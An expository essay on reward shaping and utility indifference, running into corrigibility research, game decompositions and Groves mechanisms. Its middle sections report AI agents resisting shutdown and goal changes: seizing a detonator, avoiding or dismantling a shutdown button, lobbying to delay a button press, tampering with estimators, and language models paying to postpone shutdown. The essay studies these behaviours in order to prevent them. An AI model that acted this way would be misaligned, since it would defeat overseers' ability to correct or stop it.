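| Added to each step | Total for 5 steps | Total for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 |

Adding 0.5 favours the long route by 7.5 units, which is less than the short route's lead of 15. Adding 2 makes the long route better than the short one, and the robot would then do best by never leaving.

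Two standard exercises in reinforcement learning make the same contrast. One adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. To keep totals finite, the agent *discounts* later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts only γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number below 1. The addition is then worth

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 10 under every plan, so only the differences between rewards matter, not the signs of the rewards. The other exercise adds the constant to an *episodic* task, one that ends, such as running a maze. There the constant can change the best plan, as in the table.

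Designers sometimes subtract a constant from the reward at every step because they want to change the agent's choices. A robot that gets 1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, has no reason to hurry. Subtracting 0.01 per step makes a 5-step route worth 0.95 and a 20-step route worth 0.80, so the robot does better by taking the shorter one.

Without discounting, the expected total bonus depends only on the average length of the process. A plan that lasts exactly 10 rounds earns the same expected bonus as one that lasts 5 or 15 with equal chance. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per round is worth about 6.5 over 10 rounds, 4.1 over 5 and 7.9 over 15. The uncertain plan then averages about 6.0, so the bonus favours the fixed-length plan.

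### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards for progress, because a robot that earns nothing until it finds the exit may wander for a long time before it learns anything. But such rewards can backfire. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward over and over.

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem of 1999 identifies a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each position s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. (The usual word for a position is "state", but here it means a situation that the agent's own acts can change.) A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

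F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the maze has an entrance with potential 2, a hall with 6, a garden with 9 and an exit with 0, and that γ = 0.9. Moving from the entrance to the garden earns 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1. Moving from the garden to the exit earns −9, or −8.1 after one step of discounting.

| Route | Extra rewards after discounting | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance, hall, exit | 3.4 − 5.4 | −2 |
| Entrance, garden, exit | 6.1 − 8.1 | −2 |
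| Entrance, hall, entrance, garden, exit | 3.4 − 3.78 + 4.941 − 6.561 | −2 |

The total is the same because the agent gains the potential of each position on arriving and loses the same amount, discounted equally, on leaving. Everything cancels except at the two ends. For a run of N steps from s₀ to s_N, the sum is:

γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. So this v meets even the strong version of the condition, although the agent controls every reward that goes into it. Individual moves around a loop can still earn positive rewards (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*), but the agent cannot raise its overall return by looping.

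Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potentials may change during training, as long as the agent loses on leaving a place what it gained on arriving there. If the hall had a potential of 6 when the agent arrived, the agent must lose 6 on leaving, even if the hall's potential has since risen to 10. Bahrpeyma warns that programs that learn from stored experience can break this rule by recomputing the arrival term with a newer potential and leaving the departure term unchanged.

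### Where the process ends

In a task that ends, γ^N × Φ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent may be able to influence it by choosing where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, both one step from a position with potential 0. One exit has reward 100 and potential 10, and the other has reward 0 and potential 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the totals after shaping are 100 + 9 = 109 and 0 + 900 = 900, so the agent picks the exit with reward 0.

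Cancelling the extra reward on the last move does not solve the problem, because the same difference can arise one move earlier. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends, even if the run ends only because time is up. The position where such a run stops can keep its usual potential in other runs that pass through it.

The bonus in the maze fails for the same reason. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step is a shaping reward with a potential of −10 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. To make the bonus safe, the designer has to set the exit's potential to 0, which raises the bonus for the last step from 1 to 10. The robot then receives as much for leaving as it would have collected by staying forever, so the bonus gives it no reason to linger.

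### Is any other form safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that only extra rewards that come from a potential are safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma points out that other forms may still be safe in a particular environment, so the converse does not mean, as people sometimes assume, that every useful extra reward must come from a potential.

One can see why by ignoring discounting. If an extra reward does not come from a potential, there are two routes between the same positions that earn different totals of it, say 5 and 3. In an environment where these are the only routes and the original reward favours the second by 1, adding the extra reward makes the agent choose the first instead. The earlier argument that equal expectations are necessary for v to be harmless for every utility function used the same reasoning.

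For a known environment with a fixed number of rounds, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer. An added reward has the same expected value from every position, whatever the plan, if and only if it equals

ψ(now) − the expected value of ψ(next)

for some function ψ of the position and the round, with ψ = 0 after the last round. This is potential-based shaping with the sign reversed and with an average in place of the actual next position, so it matches the weak version of the condition. The function ψ is the W of the backward check, the amount of v still to come. With three rounds and a bonus of 2 in each, ψ is 6, then 4, then 2, then 0.

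An extra reward can also be harmless because it is too small to change which acts the agent prefers. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for finding something new. The method estimates how good each act is without the bonus, then adjusts the bonus just enough to keep worse acts below the best ones. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, Bahrpeyma reports that the method kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without a bonus. However, the method depends on the agent's estimates, whereas a potential is safe however little the agent knows.

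### An agent that is still learning

Even a potential can affect what an agent does before it has learned how the rewards add up. A robot that has just earned 6.1 for entering the garden may not know that it will lose 9 on leaving, and the extra reward would be useless as guidance if it did.

Wiewiora showed in 2003 how shaping rewards affect a simple learning program that keeps a table of estimated values. As long as the program chooses acts by comparing their estimates within a position, the rewards have the same effect on its behaviour as starting each estimate at Φ(s) instead of zero. The potential works like an initial guess, which experience gradually corrects.

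Programs that use neural networks are less predictable. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning, although in theory this only shifts every plan's total by the same amount. The theorem covers which plans are best, but not whether or how quickly a program will find them.

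### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

An observer who tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour cannot detect additions that leave that behaviour unchanged. Recent work on this problem mostly assumes that the agent chooses better acts more often, but not always. The observer can then infer from how often the agent chooses each act how strongly it prefers one to another, as well as which it likes best.

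For such agents, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in a given environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term, ignoring situations that never arise. Their result covers continuous positions and actions, such as the angles of a robot arm, while earlier results covered finite lists of them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on economic models of repeated choice.

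*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that one of the equivalent reward functions is the logarithm of each act's probability. If an agent goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, rewards of −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right reproduce its behaviour. With these rewards, every position is equally valuable after allowing for the agent's randomness, so the agent gains nothing by thinking ahead. It still behaves exactly like an agent that goes left because of what comes later.

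The two agents would behave differently if the environment changed. If someone moved the prize, an agent that goes left to get it would stop going left, but an agent with the logarithmic rewards would still go left 80% of the time.

The equivalent rewards can also be close together. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) considers designers who are unsure of the right reward and allow for every reward close to their best guess. It proves that this range always includes infinitely many rewards that rank all plans identically, because one can add any small enough multiple of a shaping term.

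### Can an agent gain by choosing when to stop?

Unlike a shaping term, Armstrong's correction term T does not have a fixed total. It only averages zero each time, so an agent that receives several corrections in a row might try to stop while their total is positive.

Suppose an agent gains or loses 1 unit on each toss of a fair coin, may toss up to three times, and stops as soon as it is ahead. It finishes 1 ahead with probability 5/8, 1 behind with probability 2/8, and 3 behind with probability 1/8. The average is 5/8 − 2/8 − 3/8 = 0, because its losses are less frequent than its wins but larger on average.

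The backward check explains why no other rule does better. At every point, stopping leaves the total unchanged, and another toss leaves it unchanged on average. A process is called a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. The *optional stopping theorem* gives conditions under which a martingale's average value when the agent stops equals its starting value, whatever stopping rule the agent uses. The MIT notes *Doob's Optional Stopping Theorem* give the example of an asset whose price is a martingale, where nobody can profit on average by timing the sale.

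The same holds for an agent that has accepted the coin bet and can ask friends how the coin landed. Each friend is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the first friend says heads, the correction is +30 and the agent stops asking. If the first friend says tails, the correction is −30 and the agent asks a second friend. The total correction then returns to 0 if the second friend says heads, or falls to about −44.1 if the second friend says tails. After one report of tails, the probability of another is 0.68, so the average total correction is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 0.68 × 44.1 = 0.

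The theorem needs conditions because some rules do beat a fair game. Any one of these is enough to rule them out:

- There is a fixed limit on the number of rounds.
- The expected number of rounds is finite, and the expected size of the next change never exceeds some fixed limit.
- The total stays within fixed limits until the agent stops.

The roulette gambler who doubles a $10 stake after every loss violates all three. The expected number of spins is only 2, but the stakes have no limit. Evans (2024), in *Probability and Stochastic Processes II*, states a more general condition that shows where the profit comes from: the probability that the gambler is still playing after n rounds, multiplied by the average total in that case, must shrink to zero as n grows. After ten losses in a row, which have a probability of 1/1,024, the gambler is down $10,230, and the product is about −$9.99. As n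 grows, the product approaches −$10, which matches in size the $10 that the gambler seems certain to win.

Betting small stakes can also produce a positive expected gain if there is no limit on time or debt. Someone who bets $1 at a time and stops when $1 ahead will eventually succeed with probability 1, but the expected number of bets is infinite. If the same person has only $99 to lose, they win $1 with probability 0.99 and lose $99 with probability 0.01, for an average gain of zero. McDonald (2006) likewise finds in *Notes on Doubling Strategies* that repeating a fair gamble yields a positive expected gain for someone with unlimited funds who can play forever.

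Such a scheme cannot work with the corrections for the coin bet. The bet's expected utility starts at 50 and always stays between 0 and 100, so the corrections total between −50 and +50, however many friends the agent asks.

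## Compensating terms for agents whose goals change

Armstrong wanted to apply his result to AI systems that would accept a change of goals without trying to cause or prevent it. He proposed compensating the agent for each change, and the difficulty is setting the right amount.

*Proper value learning through indifference* starts with a bargain. A donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. A friend offers to give £9 a day to the malaria charity if the donor switches to Oxfam. The donor can accept and lose nothing by their own standards.

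With an artificial agent, the designer can pay in utility instead of money. Let v be the agent's utility function before the change and w its utility function afterwards. (Here v is a whole utility function, not an added quantity.) Let v→w be the event that the change goes through and v→v the event that it fails. The agent maximises U, which equals v before the change, and w plus a fixed payment after it. Armstrong's first version of the payment copied the donor's bargain:

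E(v | v→v) − E(v | v→w)

The corrected version subtracts the expected value of the new function instead of the old one:

E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w)

Suppose v is the number of roses a gardening robot grows, and the robot expects to grow 50 if nobody changes its goal. The table gives its expected U after three possible changes. In the last, the robot starts to value only cabbages and expects to grow 80 cabbages and 5 roses.

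| New goal | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| w = v − 10 | 40 + 50 − 50 = 40 | 40 + 50 − 40 = 50 |
| w = v + 10 | 60 + 50 − 50 = 60 | 60 + 50 − 60 = 50 |
| w = number of cabbages | 80 + 50 − 5 = 125 | 80 + 50 − 80 = 50 |

Subtracting 10 from every utility doesn't change how the robot gardens, so the first version gives it no compensation. But the robot's total drops from 50 to 40, and it would sacrifice up to 10 roses to prevent the change. If the change adds 10 instead, the robot would sacrifice up to 10 roses to cause it. The donor's bargain is a poor guide because the donor judges the result by the old values, while the robot's total after the change is in units of w.

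The corrected version works for any w:

E(w | v→w) + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w) = E(v | v→v)

The right-hand side is what the robot would have expected if the change had failed. The robot's expected gain from the change is therefore zero, just as the average correction for new evidence is zero.

### Making an event irrelevant

Unlike the irrelevant terms in the earlier examples, this compensating term is meant to change what the agent does. Adding 7 to utility when a coin lands heads leaves an agent's choices unchanged because the agent cannot influence the coin. The compensating term is −30 if the robot switches to cabbages and 0 otherwise. If the robot can make the switch more likely, the term's expected value differs between its acts, so adding the term can change which act it chooses. Without the term, the robot would expect 80 from switching and 50 from staying as it is, so it would try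 to get the programmers to switch it. The designer chooses the term to cancel this difference, which makes the robot indifferent to the switch.

The idea goes back to a scenario in which a human guards an AI and holds a detonator for explosives that would destroy it. An ordinary AI that planned to misbehave would first take control of the detonator or the human. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the AI indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. For each possible history up to that event, the designer adjusts the utility of every world in which the AI blows up by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds in which it survives.

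If the AI expects 100 units of utility when it survives and 0 when it doesn't, 100 units are added to every world with an explosion. The AI then gains nothing by taking control of the detonator, and won't do so if it would lose any utility in the process. The designer can make the explosion almost certain once the human presses the detonator, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the AI's utility function. A quantum measurement is useful because the AI cannot learn the result early. If the AI could rule out survival in advance, the formula would need the average utility of worlds with zero probability.

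*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same kind of compensating term to a robot with two jobs at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges to be 18 or over. Humans check 1% of its decisions, and it loses a point for each mistake they find. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and the robot judges this by appearance and is right two-thirds of the time.

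The robot expects about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. A compensating term, added when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancels the points it expects to earn from drinks. Only the penalties then affect its choice at the door. They average 1/300 of a point per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults and 1/200 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them only to people who look like adults. At the bar, it still serves anyone who has a wristband.

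### Bets against the change

Until its goal changes, an agent with this compensating term acts as though the change will fail. Suppose the gardening robot can grow 30 roses today, or spend today preparing the soil and grow 50 tomorrow. It knows that the programmers will switch its goal to cabbages tonight. It still prepares the soil, because the compensating term depends on how many roses it would have grown if the switch had failed. Tomorrow it grows cabbages, so it grows no roses on either day.

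The robot will also bet against the change at any odds. Suppose someone offers it one extra rose if the switch fails, in return for all its cabbages if the switch succeeds. The extra rose raises E(v | v→v) by 1. Losing the cabbages lowers w and E(w | v→w) by the same amount, so the loss does not change the total. The robot therefore accepts, even if it is nearly certain that the switch will succeed.

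Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and argues that indifference requires this. The agent at least keeps accurate beliefs. Convincing it instead that nobody will ever press the button would give a powerful system a false belief, with effects that are hard to predict.

Accurate beliefs about shutdown do not help if the agent gives them no weight. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) object that an agent acting as if shutdown were impossible has no incentive to remain able to shut down safely. A crane designed this way would not avoid holding a load in the air when its operators were about to switch it off.

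### Protecting the button

An agent that is indifferent to a button also has no reason to look after it. As Armstrong noted, an AI that needs raw materials might dismantle the button.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a counterexample from this weakness. In it, an AI's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. Its designers have programmed it to obey a shutdown command, but it can receive the command only in a particular situation, which it can avoid. If it shuts down, it gets the reward it would have expected from continuing from that point.

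If avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly worse off, the AI doesn't avoid it, and the human can stop a faulty AI in time. But if avoiding the button brings a slight gain, perhaps because the AI can reuse the parts, the AI avoids it. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the human has preferences under which they lose 50 units from the error. This is an average loss of 2.5 units, and since the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy makes the AI worth using.

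One could instead set the compensating term equal to what the AI would get by avoiding the shutdown button. The AI would then be exactly indifferent, so its choice would be undefined. Carey also considers breaking ties by having the AI defer to the human, but it would then defer in every situation where shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Avoiding the button in Carey's game could also represent removing the parts that carry out the shutdown command. The same problem arises when an agent builds other agents, because an AI that is indifferent to its own button has no particular reason to install one in a successor.

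A reader of the 2014 post also worried that an AI indifferent to changes in its goals would let a saboteur change them. Armstrong replied that the AI would accept only changes that trigger the compensating term and would resist all others. The designers therefore have to specify which changes trigger it, for example those that follow certain conversations with certain people. The term gives the AI no reason to interfere with that rule, but it doesn't ensure that the designers have chosen a good one.

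### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to give the agent a reason to protect the mechanism. The example is a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 point for each electric car, until the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to move the button press earlier or later.

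Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay, and with enough influence it put off the button press for all 25 steps of the run. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied to have the button pressed sooner. The right figure is hard to choose in advance, and if people choose it when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about that too.

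Holtman's agent calculates the compensating term itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the total reward it would have expected under the old rewards minus the total it expects under the new ones. With this term, the agent did not lobby at any of the levels of influence shown. It built petrol cars until the public pressed the button and then switched to electric ones.

The other part of the construction concerns where the reward function is. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found that the designs they examined failed the requirement about successors. Holtman attributes this partly to a model in which the reward function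 lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can change it. The agent uses its present rewards, including the compensating term, to judge what a successor would do. A successor with different rewards would usually act differently and so score lower on the present ones. When the simulated agent could rewrite its own rewards, it avoided every change that would have altered its later behaviour. Holtman proves that the full design meets all five requirements in a large class of worlds.

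Outside that class, the agent may give up the compensating term if it is offered enough in return. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars for deleting the term. It refused four cars and accepted six. When the agent faced a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its rewards, it took more than 5,000 cars to persuade it. But a penalty that large might also lead the agent to devote excessive resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to alter its rewards.

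The compensating term also does not cancel other reasons to tamper with the button. Holtman's agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Carey found the same weakness. Holtman proposes building the machine so that tampering always leaves the agent worse off, which he expects to be fairly easy.

### Profiting from bad estimates

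The payment depends on estimates, so an agent that expects a change can gain by distorting them. Suppose the gardening robot tampers with its estimator so that it predicts 60 roses without the switch and 70 cabbages with it, instead of 50 and 80. The payment becomes 60 − 70 = −10 instead of −30. The robot still expects to grow 80 cabbages, so its expected total after the switch is 80 − 10 = 70. This is 20 more than it would get with the untampered estimator, so the robot now wants the switch.

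The robot also needs its estimator for planning, so it will not wreck it completely, but it may still gain from small distortions. One could add a second compensating term that cancels any gain from distortion but not the benefits of a real improvement in the estimator. This term is unnecessary if the agent can adopt only estimators whose predictions it expects to equal its present ones on average. The distorted estimator does not meet this condition, because the robot knows that the estimator's predictions will be too high for roses and too low for cabbages.

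### Ways to avoid the tie

Two proposals from 2025 addressed the weakness of exact indifference. *Corrigibility Transformation* starts with indifference and then breaks the tie. The agent chooses between two versions of each act, one that rejects updates to its goal and one that accepts them. For either version, its reward is the long-run value the act would have if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore has no reason to protect its goal for the future, and the bonus makes it prefer to accept updates.

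*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several utility functions in strict order of priority instead of using compensation. The ordinary task comes last, and one of the higher functions rewards the agent for keeping its off switch working. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a higher function, so such an agent would not disable the switch for an extra 1% of production.

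### No preference between long and short runs

A third approach gives up the single utility function. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything an agent does before it shuts down. The agent picks the better of two runs of equal length, but chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however good either is. No utility function can represent these preferences, because a much better long run would have to score higher than a short one.

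For real agents, each act usually leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so they seldom choose between runs of known length. Thornley proves that, under certain further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility as though it could not influence the chance of each length. It will therefore not give anything up to delay shutdown.

The training method divides practice into series of rounds that look identical to the agent. In each round, it multiplies the agent's reward by

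λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number below 1, n is how many earlier rounds in the series had the same length, i is the number of the current round, and k is the number of lengths available. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it does so again, and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short run. Because the agent cannot tell which round it is in, it does best by choosing each length half the time.

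Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the run longer. They measured *neutrality*, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often, and *usefulness*, the share it collects of the coins available at its chosen length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models' prompts offered a better and a worse result for each length, on tasks such as writing a policy memo.

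| System | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: new method | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), unseen grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, unseen tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, unseen tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the comparison is an agent with ordinary rewards, and in the other rows it is the same language model before the extra training.

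*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also used a harder test of whether the language models would give up some of their score to postpone shutdown, a kind of choice that was not in this training. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but doing so takes time and lowers both scores by 1. Reducing the chance raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its score would do it. A model that treated the chances as fixed would count only the lost point and refuse.

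Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the more likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The training clearly carried over to the new kind of choice, though a model that had fully learned the principle would never pay.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such agents give up too much. The measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that choose the same length, so it doesn't count coins lost by stopping early. A fully neutral agent chooses the short run half the time even when the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary, because the usual arguments that agents will resist shutdown don't show that they would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe.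 An agent that cares at all about what people want could take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be disastrous.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

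## Games and payoffs that depend only on others

In most of the earlier examples, the agent could not influence events such as a coin toss or the weather. In a game, it also cannot influence the other players' choices. Luce and Raiffa's rule for decision tables also applies here. If each column stands for another player's choice instead of a state, adding a constant to a column leaves the ranking of the rows unchanged.

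Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of a player who receives an extra $10 whenever her opponent plays his third strategy. She gets the $10 whatever she does herself, so it gives her no reason to change her play. In general, let x be what the other players do, and let v(x) be any quantity that depends only on x. For any two of the player's own strategies a and b:

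[u(a, x) + v(x)] − [u(b, x) + v(x)] = u(a, x) − u(b, x)

If the other players randomise, v(x) is replaced by its average, which is the same whether the player chooses a or b, as long as that choice is not evidence about what the others choose.

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other players are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response. Adding v doesn't change any player's best responses, so it doesn't change the Nash equilibria, even if each player has a different v.

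Tewolde also proves a converse for rules that replace each payoff with some function of that payoff, where the function may differ between players and between outcomes. If such a rule preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, it can only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add a term that depends only on the others' choices. Other changes may still preserve the equilibria of a particular game.

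### The non-strategic part

In the battle of the sexes game, a couple would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Each gets 3 from a joint trip to their favourite, 2 from a joint trip to the other's, and 0 if they go separately. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) adds 1 to the opera lover's payoff whenever the football fan goes to the opera. Both joint trips are still equilibria, and the only difference at these equilibria is that the opera lover now gets 4 from a joint trip to the opera.

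*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that the addition can change which strategy has the best guaranteed payoff, so it can matter to someone who chooses by that rule instead. Before the addition, the opera lover could get 0 at either venue. Afterwards, going to the football guarantees at least 1, while going to the opera could still yield 0.

Candogan and colleagues use such additions to split any finite game into parts. For each combination of the others' choices, they average a player's payoffs over that player's own strategies. These averages are the *non-strategic* part of the game, and subtracting them leaves a remainder that contains all the incentives. Subtracting some other function of the others' choices would also preserve the incentives, but using the average gives every game exactly one remainder. If a game has only a non-strategic part,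 no player's choice affects their own payoff, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) calls this a *passive* game.

The remainder splits again into a *potential* part and a *harmonic* part. In the potential part, a player's gain from changing strategy equals the change in one common score, so the players act as though they shared a goal. The harmonic part captures conflicts such as rock-paper-scissors, where the players can cycle through the same strategies, each gaining in turn by switching.

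A game with two players and two strategies each has eight payoffs. Candogan and colleagues count four independent numbers in the non-strategic part, three in the potential part and one in the harmonic part. The four non-strategic numbers, half of the total, do not affect which strategy pairs are equilibria.

### The prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

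A player whose opponent cooperates gets 3 or 5, which averages 4. A player whose opponent defects gets 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. These two averages are the non-strategic part:

| Outcome for a player | Payoff | Non-strategic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

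Defecting is better by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, both in the original game and in the remainder. Two players who each maximise their own payoff will therefore defect in both games. Both would have done better by cooperating in the original game, where mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 instead of 1, but worse in the remainder, where it gives each of them −1 instead of 0.5.

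The harmonic part of the prisoner's dilemma is zero. The players have the same incentives as a team with a shared score of 0 if both cooperate, 2 if only one defects and 3 if both defect. Such a team would do best if both players defected. The conflict between individual and common interest comes entirely from the non-strategic part of each player's payoff, which depends only on the other player's choice.

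A different v can reverse whether each outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In the original game, mutual defection is the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal. If we subtract 6 from each player's payoff when the other cooperates and 1 when the other defects, mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each −3, and both get −1 if only one defects. The incentives are unchanged, but mutual defection is now the only Pareto optimal outcome.

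Candogan and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, a suitable change to its non-strategic part makes those equilibria exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes. So v can determine whether the result is good or bad for all the players, even though none of them has any reason to consider it.

Nobody can therefore tell from the players' incentives alone whether they are heading for a bad result. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies learning rules that respond only to the strategic part of a game, and judges the results by "strategic Pareto optimality", a standard that ignores the non-strategic part. This standard is useful for studying what players can learn, but it rates mutual defection the same whether the game is the prisoner's dilemma, where the players get 1 each and could have had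 3, or the version where mutual defection is best for everyone.

### Groves mechanisms

Economists deliberately use payoff terms that depend only on others when they design ways for a group to make decisions. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a company whose head relies on information from the managers of semi-independent units, and looked for pay rules that would lead the managers to report accurately. The same idea works whenever a group must choose among several options and the participants can make and receive payments.

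Each participant reports how much each option is worth to them in money, and the organiser picks the option with the highest reported total. Each participant then pays:

h(others' reports) − the total value the others report for the chosen option

If this amount is negative, the participant receives money. Here h can be any function of the others' reports. After the payment, the participant is left with:

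own value of the chosen option + the others' reported value of it − h(others' reports)

If the participant reports truthfully, the organiser maximises the sum of the first two terms. A false report can only lead the organiser to an option where that sum is the same or lower. The participant's own report does not affect h, so h gives no reason to lie. This holds whatever the others report, so the participant doesn't need to assign probabilities to their reports.

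Guo, Markakis and colleagues write in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) that Bengt Holmström's 1979 work implies that, in many settings, Groves mechanisms are the only payment schemes that always choose the best option and always make honesty optimal. In those settings, the designer can choose only h, the part of each agent's payment that depends only on what the others report.

Suppose three bidders want a single item, which is worth $90 to A, $60 to B and $30 to C. If all three are honest, A gets the item under any choice of h, but the payments vary a great deal:

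| | h = 0 | Second-price auction | Second-price auction with rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 0 | pays 60 | pays 50 |
| B | receives 90 | pays 0 | receives 10 |
| C | receives 90 | pays 0 | receives 20 |
| Organiser | loses 180 | receives 60 | receives 20 |

With h = 0, the scheme is very expensive for the organiser, who has to pay B and C $90 each because A values the item at $90. Edward Clarke solved this by setting h to the highest total value that the others could have had without the participant. For A this is $60, because B would have won. For B and C it is $90, which cancels what they would have received. The result is a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) describes each participant as paying for the harm that their presence does to the others, which here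 is B's loss of an item worth $60 to B.

Neither bidder would gain by bidding dishonestly in this case. B could win by bidding $100, but would then pay $90 for something worth $60 to B. If A bid between $60 and $90, A would still win and pay $60, but bidding less than $60 would mean losing the auction and a gain of $30.

A seller is happy to keep the $60. But if the bidders are, for example, airlines sharing out take-off slots, there may be no seller, and any money that leaves the group is wasted. Returning a third of the revenue to each bidder would keep the money in the group, but it would destroy the incentive to bid honestly, because B's bid determines the revenue. B could raise its bid from $60 to $89, still lose, and receive about $29.70 instead of $20.

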